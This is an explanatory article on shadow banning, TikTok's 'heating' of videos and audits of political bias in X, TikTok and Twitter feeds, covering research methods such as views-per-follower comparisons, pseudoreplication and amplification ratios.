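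In January 2025, Meta reversed its policy of showing people fewer political posts. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, called the policy "a pretty blunt approach" and said that political posts would return to Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Facebook would rank political posts from accounts a user follows much like any other post, using signals such as likes and views. Neither the policy nor its reversal required anyone to judge whether a post was false, harmful or badly made. A rule that treats all political posts alike can still affect candidates unequally, because a new candidate depends more on recommendations than an incumbent with millions of followers does.

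### Heating on TikTok

Staff can also increase the reach of chosen posts. In January 2023 Forbes reported that TikTok employees could "heat" a video by placing it in For You feeds until it reached a set number of views. According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for around 1–2% of all daily views. TikTok told Forbes that heated videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds. Both figures could be correct, because a few videos can collect a large share of the views.

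According to Forbes, TikTok used heating to attract celebrities and businesses by giving them large audiences. Some employees also misused it to promote their own accounts or those of friends. TikTok did not label heated videos, so viewers could mistake a staff decision for ordinary popularity. Forbes did not show that the company used heating to help a party or candidate. Because a feed has limited room, heating one video slightly reduces the reach of others, but their creators have no penalty to discover or appeal.

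### Arguments for and against

The main argument for visibility reduction is that it does less harm than removal. Ana's followers can still find a demoted video on her profile, and she can still send people a link to it. If the platform demoted the video by mistake, it can lift the penalty, and nothing has been erased. Reduction also gives platforms an option between deleting material that is unpleasant or misleading but breaks no rule and recommending it like anything else.

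The argument for secrecy is narrower and applies mostly to spam. Spammers who are notified of a limit learn which accounts to abandon and which wording to change. If they don't know about the limit, they may go on posting to almost nobody. The argument is weak for a journalist or candidate who posts under their own name, wants to follow the rules and can't easily start again with a new account.

Martínez Elebi and Cortés Roshdestvensky argue against covertly reducing a post's reach, drawing on interviews with Latin American activists, journalists and others. People who suspect a shadow ban try to guess how the system works, disguise words they think it penalizes, and ask others to check whether their posts are visible. They cannot appeal because nobody has told them of a decision. The study also cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which treats expression and its dissemination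 as inseparable, so the right to speak includes the right to use available means to reach an audience.

Interviews can document this burden but not how often the suspicions are right. That uncertainty is one of the harms of secrecy, since people whose posts are merely unpopular will also suspect a penalty. Telling users about restrictions removes much of the problem, and EU law already requires platforms to give reasons for most of them. A delayed report like X's may be a reasonable compromise where spam is a serious risk, if it identifies the restricted posts.

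### What models predict about covert reduction

*Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* (Chen and Zaman, 2024) uses a mathematical model to test whether a platform could influence opinion by hiding posts. Simulated users change their opinions in response to the posts they see, and an optimization program chooses which posts to suppress to move those opinions towards a target. In simulations on the structure of real social networks, the program could shift opinions in a chosen direction and either increase or decrease polarization. No real people took part, so the results show what could happen under the model's assumptions.

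Their most troubling result is that a policy designed to push opinion one way can look neutral. In an invented example, opinions run from 0 on the left to 100 on the right, and people move a tenth of the way towards any post they read. Carla, at 50, follows accounts at 30 and 70, whose posts cancel out. David, at 80, follows the same account at 70 and another at 95. The platform hides one account from each side, the one at 30 from Carla and the one at 70 from David. Both people then move right, Carla to 52 and David to 81.5.

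The platform has suppressed one left-wing account and one right-wing account, yet both readers have moved right. An auditor who counted the suppressed accounts on each side would find no imbalance. The auditor would need to know who was prevented from seeing each post, and even a complete list of the tags in the Twitter Files would not include that.

Such a plan would require good estimates of users' opinions and control over which viewers see each post. Onyx Digital found that X's label format has a field for limiting a label to particular viewers, but found no evidence of whether or how X uses it. The model also depends on how people react to what they read. If Carla and David instead reacted against posts they disagreed with, the same policy could push them to the left.

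## How can outsiders tell whether an account is being suppressed?

Suppose Ana's videos usually get about 1,000 views each, but her last five got about 400 each. The platform may have penalized her, or it may have changed its ranking for everyone. Her videos may have become duller, or her followers may be spending less time on the app. She can't tell which from her view counts alone.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Why the evidence can mislead |
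|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Other people can't find her account or videos in search | Many penalties only lower a score, so nothing goes missing |
| Ranking change | Similar accounts lose views at the same time | A penalty on a whole topic would do the same |
| Weaker videos | Fewer viewers like or share them | A demoted video may reach different viewers, who react differently |
| Smaller audience | Her followers are less active everywhere | Only the platform can see this |

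In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, nearly one in ten American social media users believed that a platform had shadow banned them. Most commonly, they had noticed a fall in engagement (44%), according to Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*. Almost as many (42%) had looked for their posts from a second account, which is a much better test.

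### Searching for missing accounts

*Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, by the French computer scientists Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, describes software that checked more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for three restrictions in April 2020. Under a suggestion ban, Twitter never suggested the account while someone typed in the search box. Under a search ban, the account was missing from search results, even for its exact username. Under a ghost ban, other people saw "This tweet is unavailable" in place of the user's posts in a conversation. The suggestion ban, the mildest of the three, was the most common. It affected 41,071 profiles, compared with 23,219 for the search ban and 3,681 for the ghost ban, and many profiles had more than one restriction.

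The researchers started from four groups of accounts and followed replies and retweets to other users. They found at least one restriction on 2.34% of profiles around randomly chosen accounts, 1.97% around suspected bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around members of the French parliament.

Twitter had blamed software faults for such restrictions, so the researchers tested whether a random fault could explain the pattern. If every user had the same 2.34% chance of being affected, a network of 703 accounts should contain about 16 restricted ones, but one such network contained about 319. Across the random group, 9.3% of the people connected to a restricted user were also restricted, four times the overall rate.

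These results rule out a fault that affects users at random, but many software faults aren't random. A badly designed spam filter would also affect clusters of people who behave alike. The clustering does not show that Twitter was targeting opinions, and the study did not compare left-wing with right-wing accounts.

*Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) looked more closely at who was affected, testing about 25,000 American accounts in six rounds from June 2020 to June 2021. The accounts came from 1,607 counties, and each round used shadowban.eu, a public checking site, according to a later poster by Jaidka, Churina and colleagues, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* The site checked for the same three restrictions and for a fourth, in which readers had to click "show more replies" to see what the user had written.

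An early version of the study, *An audit of Twitter’s shadowban sanctions in the United States* (2021), reported that 6.2% of 41,092 accounts had been restricted at least once. This is consistent with the lower French figure of 2.34%, which came from a single check for fewer kinds of restriction.

Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be restricted, and verified or older accounts were less likely. Twitter was also more likely to hide the replies of people who posted offensive tweets or tweeted about politics, and according to the published abstract, this applied to both left and right. That is evidence against a general penalty on conservatives, but only weak evidence about the prominent accounts in the Twitter Files, because a sample of ordinary users would contain hardly any accounts that senior executives handled personally. The patterns also changed quickly. Jaidka and colleagues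 found that hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with restrictions in 2020 but not in 2021.

These direct tests rarely produce false positives, because an account that is missing from search is less visible, whatever the reason. But an account can pass every test and still lose most of its audience to a score penalty, so the percentages above are minimums.

The tests have also become harder to run. Galeazzi and colleagues point out that X has restricted academic access to its data since June 2023. Platforms may also act against the test accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that TikTok banned five of the researchers' automated accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it finished. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the audit could not go ahead. A hidden restriction on a test account would be worse than an open ban, because researchers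 might mistake its effects for the platform's normal behaviour.

### Comparing views with followers

View counts can reveal penalties that search tests miss, because anything that reduces a post's audience should lower its view count. Galeazzi and colleagues used two collections totaling more than 40 million tweets, both of which included view counts. One covered military aid to Ukraine between November 2022 and March 2023, and the other covered the 2024 US election.

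Popular accounts naturally get more views, so researchers have divided each tweet's views by its author's follower count. A tweet with 500 views from an account with 1,000 followers scores 0.5, as does one with 50,000 views from an account with 100,000 followers. The researchers treat follower count as a prediction of how many people should see a tweet, and a low score as a sign that something reduced its audience.

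| Debate | Comparison | Median views per follower |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Tweets with no link / with a link to a news site | 0.246 / 0.033 |
| Ukraine | Ordinary users for / against military aid | 0.118 / 0.136 |
| Ukraine | The Kyiv Independent / RT, the Russian state broadcaster | 0.084 / 0.007 |
| US election | Tweets with no link / with a link to a news site | 0.056 / 0.012 |
| US election | Ordinary users for / against Trump | 0.049 / 0.048 |
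| US election | Donald Trump / Kamala Harris | 0.132 / 0.030 |

The clearest result is the difference between tweets with and without links, which Galeazzi and colleagues put at about eightfold in the Ukraine data and fourfold in the election data. The difference did not depend much on the linked site's political leaning or reliability. They conclude that the algorithm penalizes links, but it might do so without any rule about them. Someone who clicks a link leaves the platform and may not return to like or reply, so a system that ranks by predicted engagement could learn to show such tweets to fewer people.

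The kinds of account that post links could also explain part of the gap. One very active account in the election data posted 38 times a day, and 97.5% of its tweets linked to other websites. Its followers may have stopped paying attention. Comparing the same account's tweets with and without links would deal with this problem.

Galeazzi and colleagues found no systematic political penalty. Ordinary users on opposite sides had similar scores in both debates, as did the most prominent accounts. A user's score was also almost unrelated to the scores of the people who interacted with them. These results could still be consistent with the clusters that Le Merrer and colleagues found, because restrictions that affect about 2% of accounts would hardly show up in averages across all users.

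The comparisons between individual accounts are much weaker evidence. RT's tweets got about a twelfth as many views per follower as the Kyiv Independent's, although viewers of both retweeted at similar rates. Galeazzi and colleagues say this strongly supports the idea that Twitter reduced RT's visibility. Twitter may have done so, but two news outlets can also differ in the share of their followers who are inactive, automated or living in countries where the account is blocked.

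Trump's lead over Harris is even harder to interpret. His viewers retweeted less often than hers, which the researchers take as a sign that the algorithm may have helped him. But people also look at a famous politician's posts out of curiosity or dislike, without wanting to share them. The next section covers audits that recorded what X recommended, which are better evidence on whether it favoured his side.

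### A gap that disappeared

Ibrahim and Girmay show how easily view counts can lead to a false accusation of suppression. They recorded the views of 2,753 TikTok videos every hour for most of April 2026, which gave them 556,946 measurements. The videos came from 67 accounts chosen in advance to represent both sides of three subjects: Donald Trump, US immigration enforcement, and Israel and Palestine.

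Pro-Palestinian videos appeared to get fewer views per follower than pro-Israeli ones when every measurement from one side was compared with every measurement from the other. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two sides did not really differ, was 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

They then gave each account a single value, based on its typical video, and the gap almost vanished (p = 0.81). In a random pair with one account from each side, the pro-Israeli account would have the higher value about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

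The main error in the first analysis is called pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as if they were independent. Suppose researchers measure 20 accounts 1,000 times each. They have 20,000 measurements, but an account that is popular at noon is usually still popular at one o'clock. If two measurements of the same account have a correlation of 0.5, the amount of independent information is

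**20,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.5) ≈ 40**

The 20,000 measurements therefore carry about as much information as 40 independent observations. Researchers who ignored this would report a margin of error about 22 times too small, and almost any chance difference between the two groups would look conclusive. At a correlation of 0.98, the same data would equal about 20 independent observations, one for each account.

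In the TikTok data, the correlation between measurements of the same video was 0.98, so the 173,050 measurements of videos on the three subjects carried about as much information as 960 independent ones, or roughly one per video. Even 960 overstates the evidence about the two sides, because the Israel–Palestine videos came from only 25 accounts.

Ibrahim and Girmay confirmed the problem by randomly assigning accounts to sides 3,000 times, so that no real difference between the sides could exist. They still found a significant gap 95% of the time when they analyzed hourly measurements, but only 4% of the time when they analyzed accounts, close to the 5% expected by chance.

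The two sides also differed in ways that had nothing to do with their opinions:

- **Followers.** The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, but on this subject views hardly rose with followers. If two accounts get the same views and one has 3.6 times the followers, its views per follower are only 28% of the other's, with no suppression at all.
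- **Age of the videos.** Half of the pro-Israeli videos were at least 128 hours old when the recording began, so they had already collected views. The median for pro-Palestinian videos was under an hour.
- **Language.** Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and pro-Israeli accounts almost never did, so a gap between the sides could be a gap between Arabic and English audiences.

Galeazzi and colleagues' score has the same follower problem, because it also divides views by followers. Their result about links covers far too many accounts to come from pseudoreplication alone, but they calculated its tiny p-values by treating each tweet as independent, so those p-values deserve little weight.

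After adjusting for followers and age, Ibrahim and Girmay's best estimate was that a pro-Israeli video on TikTok got about 1.6 times as many views as a pro-Palestinian one, with a 95% confidence interval from less than half as many to more than five times as many. With so few accounts, the study could miss a difference that would matter a great deal to the people affected, so it does not show that TikTok treats the two sides equally. It was also designed to compare accounts, so it could miss penalties on a few of an account's posts.

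One difference did hold at the account level. Pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump videos got more likes, shares and saves per view, which the researchers think reflects a more committed audience. However, Galeazzi and colleagues treated RT's low views as suspicious because its audience shared its posts as readily as the Kyiv Independent's did. By that reasoning, videos that get more engagement but no more views might be the ones being penalized. A platform that stopped recommending a video to strangers could raise its engagement rate, since the remaining viewers would mostly be fans. Engagement per view therefore can't show whether a platform is suppressing an account.

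### What affected users can establish

People who believe a platform has restricted them can supply details that outsiders would not otherwise find. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked for examples of censorship of content about Israel and Palestine, in English, Arabic and Hebrew and from any viewpoint. It reviewed 1,285 reports, and *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) includes the 1,050 that had enough evidence. Almost all of these were about Instagram and Facebook, and all but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians.

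Most of the restrictions, such as deleted posts, suspended accounts and lost features, were visible to the user, and a screenshot of Meta's notice is strong evidence of them. The report also lists at least 100 cases of shadow banning, in which people sent earlier engagement figures to show that their reach had fallen. Those cases have the same weakness as Ana's complaint, unless the account had also disappeared from search.

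The ratio of 1,049 to 1 doesn't measure bias. If a platform wrongly restricts one post in 1,000 on each side, and one side posts ten times as much, that side will have ten times as many genuine complaints. The ratio also depends on who saw the appeal, who trusted Human Rights Watch and who kept evidence. Human Rights Watch warns that its cases may not reflect the overall distribution of censorship. A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility is a better basis for concern about unequal treatment. It concluded that Meta's actions in May 2021 appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination.

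Complaints can also help investigators decide what to test. Hundreds of users had accused Instagram of hiding pro-Palestinian posts before The Markup, a technology news site, began investigating. Its article *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) reported that Instagram had demoted images of the war, including photos of soldiers, tanks and ruined cities, and had deleted captions without warning. A filter against such images could reduce the reach of people documenting the destruction of Gaza even if it did not screen for their opinions.

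The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another US digital-rights group, collected nearly 100 examples of platforms removing or suppressing posts about abortion. Almost none of the posts broke the platforms' published rules, according to Pinsof (2025), writing for EFF. Meta removed one post that explained how to store abortion pills and said that people could get them by mail, although it had told Amnesty International the year before that it allowed educational posts about medication abortion. Comparing a decision with the company's own rules can expose a mistake without statistics. In three other cases, Meta restored the accounts of abortion providers or researchers only after press attention or help from personal contacts, according to Buckley (2025).

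Most of the EFF examples concern removals, so they are less informative about shadow banning. Thomas (2025) gives one that others could check. Instagram did not suggest the account of Kim Adamski, a sexual health educator, until someone typed her full username. This looks like the suggestion ban that researchers found on Twitter. The example doesn't show why Instagram left her out, or whether it treated educators on other subjects the same way.

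Thomas also cites a survey by the Center for Intimacy Justice, a campaign group. It covered 159 charities, creators, educators and businesses working on sexual and reproductive health, and 63% said that Meta had removed something they posted. Without answers to the same question from similar organizations in other fields, that figure cannot show whether Meta treats this subject more harshly.

### What a credible audit needs

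Researchers testing whether a platform suppresses videos about disability access, as Ana suspects, should choose accounts by a fixed rule before looking at any view counts. If they recruited people who had complained, they would mostly get accounts whose views had recently fallen, some of them by chance.

Researchers should match each account that posts about disability access with a comparison account that has a similar following, language, country and posting habits. It also helps to compare each person's videos on the subject with their other videos, because this removes many lasting differences between people. Researchers should record each video's views at the same age, such as 48 hours after posting. They should also search for the accounts from several test accounts that do not follow them, and repeat this on different days in case of a temporary fault.

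The analysis must match how the researchers collected the data. If they chose 100 accounts and compared two sides, they have about 100 independent observations, however many videos or hourly counts they recorded. They can analyze the videos individually if their statistical model accounts for the similarity between videos from the same account. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend reporting how much independent information the data contain, so that readers can tell a large sample from a small one measured many times.

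Researchers should also commit to their main comparison in advance and publish the alternatives. When Ibrahim and Girmay analysed their data in 24 defensible ways, 19 gave a statistically significant result, and the results did not all point in the same direction. Someone who wanted to accuse TikTok of bias could have picked whichever result suited them. Researchers who find no gap should report how large a gap they could have missed.

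Even an excellent outside audit can show only that one group of posts gets less reach than similar posts. To show that a penalty caused the difference, researchers need the platform's records of the restrictions it applied, or an experiment in which it applies restrictions at random. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two such experiments, with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. Outsiders cannot run one without the company's help, which is why researchers' legal right to platform data has become an important dispute in Europe.

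## Do feed algorithms favour one political side?

Most of the audits of X and TikTok around recent elections found extra exposure for the right, and one German audit also found extra exposure for a left-wing populist party. The size of the skew depends on what researchers compare the feed with. None of these audits shows that a company intended the skew.

### Favoured compared with what?

Suppose 60% of the party-political posts in an algorithmic feed come from Party A and 40% from Party B. Whether the feed favours Party A depends on the baseline used for comparison.

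| Baseline | Party A's share under that baseline | Verdict on the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | 50% | Favours A |
| Votes at the last election | 65% | Favours B |
| Posts published | 70% | Favours B |
| Chronological feed | 60% | Favours neither |
| Posts users say they want | 45% | Favours A |

All five verdicts are correct. Equal exposure is a reasonable standard for two candidates in a run-off, but it would give a party with 2% support as much exposure as the governing party. Exposure in proportion to vote share favours established parties over newcomers. A chronological feed keeps users' own choice of accounts constant, so it is the best baseline for isolating the effect of ranking. However, it leaves out recommended posts from accounts users don't follow, which fill much of the feeds on X and TikTok.

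With a chronological baseline, researchers can calculate an amplification ratio:

**amplification ratio = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the posts ÷ share of chronological-feed users who saw them − 1) × 100%**

Suppose 400,000 people have a ranked feed and 100,000 have a chronological one. Party A's posts reach 30,000 people in the first group (7.5%) and 5,000 in the second (5%). Since 7.5 is 50% more than 5, Party A's ratio is 50%. A ratio of zero would mean that ranking made no difference to the party's reach, and a negative ratio would mean that ranking reduced it. If Party B's posts reach 4.5% of the first group and 2.5% of the second, its ratio is 80%. Ranking has increased Party B's reach by a larger proportion, although Party A still reaches more people.

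### Twitter's seven-country experiment

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. The research team included Twitter employees, so it could use the company's records of which tweets had appeared on people's screens. It tracked 3,634 national legislators' accounts from April to August 2020.

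In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the amplification ratio was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The United States, Japan, France and Spain showed the same pattern. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant.

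The percentages make these gaps look larger than they are. Ranking multiplied the Canadian Conservatives' reach by 2.67 and the Liberals' by 1.43, so it increased the Conservatives' reach relative to the Liberals' by a factor of about 1.9. The equivalent factor in Britain was 1.3.

When the researchers calculated a ratio for each politician instead of each party, they found no significant link with party in the three countries they tested. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each person once, even if that person sees several of its politicians. Suppose each party has two politicians, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200. If Party A's two audiences never overlap, the party's reach grows from 200 to 400, a ratio of 100%. If Party B's audiences are separate in the chronological feed but share 100 people in the ranked one, its reach grows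 only from 200 to 300, a ratio of 50%. Ranking therefore helped right-wing parties reach more different people, but the study did not find that it gave a typical right-wing politician a bigger boost.

Ranking generally gave far-left and far-right parties, including Germany's Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a smaller boost than moderate parties in the same country. For American news, ranking amplified articles from strongly right-leaning outlets slightly more than articles from strongly left-leaning ones, but the results of other comparisons depended on the scheme used to rate the outlets.

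This audit has the strongest design of any in this section because users were randomly assigned to feeds. It probably understates the effect of ranking, since people with chronological feeds still saw tweets that others had found through ranked feeds and reshared. Its main weakness now is that it describes a system that no longer exists, because Twitter has since changed owners and replaced its ranking model.

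### Anger, and what users say they want

Ranking can also favour a style of politics. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

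The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. Participants felt worse about those opponents after reading them, by 0.17. They liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06) but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18), so Twitter's system was choosing political tweets that people reacted to but did not prefer.

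Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents were about as common as in the ranked feed. Ranking by stated preferences might therefore make a feed calmer but more one-sided, although the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

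The study's sample contained more Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole, and participants rated tweets one by one rather than scrolling through a feed. The main political effects appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users, so they are not evidence that Twitter favoured a party. But if one side's posts provoke more anger, a system that amplifies such posts will show that side more often.

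### X during the 2024 US election

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 sock-puppet accounts on X from early October to mid-November 2024 for *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning politicians and news outlets, thirty followed right-leaning ones, thirty followed a balanced set, and thirty followed nobody. None of the accounts liked, shared or replied to anything.

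The researchers listed the authors whom X recommended most to the accounts that followed nobody, giving more weight to tweets near the top of the feed. Right-leaning authors received 30% of the exposure among the top 20 and left-leaning ones 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%, so much of the gap came from a few very prominent authors. This comparison treats equal exposure as neutral. X had almost no information about the tastes of accounts that followed nobody and may have shown them whatever was popular, in which case the skew could reflect who was using X by 2024.

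The accounts with partisan follow lists mostly saw posts from their own side. Compared with the balanced accounts, left-leaning accounts saw their most amplified authors about 37% more, and right-leaning accounts saw theirs about 30% more. This comparison can detect personalization but not favouritism that applies to all users. If X had boosted Elon Musk's posts for everyone, the balanced accounts would have seen the extra posts too, and the boost would have cancelled out.

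Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used accounts that behaved more like people. Language models with 14 personas, based on census data and survey research, liked posts and followed authors from 1,120 accounts. Between 5 and 28 November 2024, the researchers compared each account's For You feed with its Following feed. The For You feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts, but not significantly more left-leaning ones. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning users, and showed right-leaning users fewer left-leaning posts than their Following feed did.

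The comparison with the Following feed makes this better evidence about the algorithm than a simple count of recommendations. However, the accounts could follow authors whom X had recommended, so the algorithm may have influenced the Following feed too. Language models may also like different posts than the people they imitate would. And the audit began on election day, so Trump's victory dominated the news for almost all of it.

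Left-leaning users might see more right-leaning posts because those posts annoy them. A study published in August 2026 found that X's algorithm prioritizes posts that provoke anger, and that this disproportionately affects Democrats (Bonk, 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*). X's formula counts angry replies like any others, so a user who argues with right-wing posts may be shown more of them.

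In a 2024 technical report, Graham and Andrejevic, two media researchers in Australia, looked for sudden changes in engagement with Musk's account and those of other prominent political figures, including Tucker Carlson, Donald Trump Jr., Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris. They found one in mid-July, around the time Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July. Views of Musk's posts then rose by 138%, while views of the comparison accounts' posts rose by 57%, according to The Independent. Relative to those accounts, Musk's views therefore rose to about 1.5 times their earlier level (2.38 ÷ 1.57). The report also found signs that Republican-leaning accounts had gained visibility over Democratic-leaning ones. Gizmodo quotes the researchers as calling this a "possible recommendation bias".

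The date is a serious problem for this argument because, as Graham has since noted, a gunman tried to kill Trump on 13 July. Interest in the election surged, and Musk, who owns the platform, had just taken a side, so his posts could have gained more than anyone else's without any change to the code. The timing also fits a deliberate boost. View counts alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but X's record of what its engineers changed that week could.

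Some conservatives believe that X leans the other way. Schneider (2025), in *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, an article for the conservative site NewsBusters, says the platform still favours Democrats in Congress over Republicans. That could be true even if the audits above are right, because the article and the audits measured different things. Ye and colleagues found that X recommended political commentators and influencers as well as politicians, especially to accounts that followed nobody. X could therefore favour Republican influencers without favouring Republican members of Congress.

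### TikTok during the same election

The largest audit of TikTok is by Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Every week from late April to early November 2024, they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever the For You page showed them. Of 567 attempts, 323 succeeded, and these accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos.

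On TikTok, accounts trained on Republican videos saw about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did, while the Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more from the opposing side. These figures appear to be percentage points, because they add up to roughly the total gap of 0.2 that the preprint *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports.

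Most of the difference in opposing content came from attack videos. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts. Videos praising the other side were rare for both groups, at 2.9% and 2.3% respectively.

The researchers tested whether popularity could explain the skew. They simulated 48 simple systems that recommended videos in proportion to public measures such as likes, comments, views and followers. None produced a Republican skew as large as the real one, and most produced a Democratic skew. Republican videos did better on four of the measures, but even the best combination of those four explained only 5.7% of the gap.

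This rules out TikTok showing everyone the most popular videos, but not ordinary engagement ranking, which on TikTok relies heavily on viewing habits that outsiders can't see. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated that a hidden measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as the four public ones combined, and consider this unlikely. But public totals are a poor guide to private viewing habits, and they partly reflect TikTok's earlier recommendations.

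The researchers matched the channels used to train the accounts by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to elected officials, while the Republican ones leaned towards independent creators. TikTok's recommendations may therefore have reflected the type of creator each group of accounts watched rather than the party, and independent creators may produce more of the kind of video TikTok recommends. The audit also covered only the first week of new accounts whose stated ages were 22 to 24, and the researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of the total.

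The skew was present in all three states, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* does not establish whether the skew was intentional, a by-product of the available content, or both. The same team's 2023 study of YouTube found a left-leaning skew in American political recommendations, so recommender systems evidently don't all lean the same way.

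### Germany's election of February 2025

Germany has several large parties, so auditors there could check whether X favoured the right in general or particular parties. For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) had two accounts follow the same 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. Every half hour for four weeks in January, the researchers saved the first 35 posts in each account's For You feed. They then compared each party's share of appearances in the feeds with its share of all tweets by 436 German politicians.

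| Party | Share of tweets | Share of feed appearances | Appearances relative to tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSW (populist left) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 7.6 |
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% | 2.5 |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% | 0.7 |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1.0% | 0.1 |

The BSW's figure is inflated because the test accounts followed seven of the 13 BSW accounts in the study, compared with eight of 67 for the AfD and nine of 71 for the SPD, and people see more posts from accounts they follow. The AfD's lead over the larger mainstream parties is harder to explain this way, because the test accounts followed a similar proportion of each of these parties' accounts.

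Engagement explains part of that lead. The average AfD post got more likes and retweets than other parties' posts. In January, AfD posts also got about twice as much engagement as they had between mid-November and mid-December, before Musk endorsed the party on 20 December. Musk was the author shown most often in the test feeds.

Prama and colleagues adjusted for views, likes, replies and other measures, and still found more appearances than expected for the BSW, the AfD and the CSU, the CDU's Bavarian sister party. The SPD and the Greens had no such advantage. Adding party to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from about 6% to 7%, so most of the variation in appearances remained unexplained. The adjustment may also hide some favouritism. If X showed a post widely because of its author, the post would collect more likes, and the model would attribute its appearances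 to those likes.

In 2020, Huszár and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking generally amplified parties like the AfD less than moderate ones. The German audit suggests that this had changed by 2025, but the two studies used different baselines. A chronological feed would also show many AfD posts to someone who followed the party's most active politicians.

Two other German tests included TikTok. One of them, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Democracy in the feed* (2025), counted how often TikTok and X recommended videos from official party accounts. On TikTok, test users saw 312 different videos from the Left party, 229 from the AfD and 175 from the SPD. But TikTok showed the AfD's videos 3,181 times, the Left's 2,295 times and the SPD's 1,179 times. Each AfD video appeared about 14 times on average, and each video from the other two parties about seven times. The AfD was also the most visible party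 on X, although it uploaded about as much as its rivals.

The campaign group Global Witness tested what political content TikTok, X and Instagram showed non-partisan users shortly before Germany's vote. Among recommended political posts from accounts the test users did not follow, it classed 78% on TikTok and 64% on X as supporting the AfD, which was polling at around 20%. It also classed 74% of political content on TikTok, 72% on X and 59% on Instagram as right-leaning, according to *Study of TikTok, X ‘For You’ feeds in Germany*. TikTok's AfD figure is higher than its figure for all right-leaning content, so the two percentages must cover different sets of posts.

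Polling support is a poor baseline for judging an algorithm, because a party's supporters may post far more than their numbers suggest, as the AfD's apparently did on TikTok. The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* describes a study of nearly 48,000 videos from February 2025, which found that ordinary users, not the party, were mainly responsible for the AfD's visibility. Fake accounts were another source. Democracy Reporting International's *Scroll for a Fake* identified TikTok accounts that impersonated German politicians or parties, and 95 of them, or 68.8%, promoted the AfD. By 18 February TikTok had removed 112 of the identified accounts, 96 of them after the group reported them.

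### Design, engagement or supply?

A feed could be skewed because staff favoured one side, because engagement ranking rewards how that side posts, because that side posts more, or for a combination of these reasons. Researchers could use the platform's records to tell these causes apart.

| Explanation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| Deliberate design | Live settings, lists of boosted or restricted accounts, dated code changes and internal messages about them |
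| Engagement ranking | The predicted reactions and final score for every candidate post |
| Supply | All eligible posts that day, including those the feed never showed |

With these records, an auditor could follow each side's share of posts through the system. Suppose right-wing posts are 55% of the political posts published in a day. They make up 60% of the political posts the system selects to score for a group of users, 70% of the top posts after scoring, and still 70% after special boosts and filters. Of the 20 points above an even split, what people published then accounts for 5, selection for another 5, scoring for 10, and the boosts and filters for none. Internal messages would still matter, because staff could have chosen the scoring weights knowing which side would benefit.

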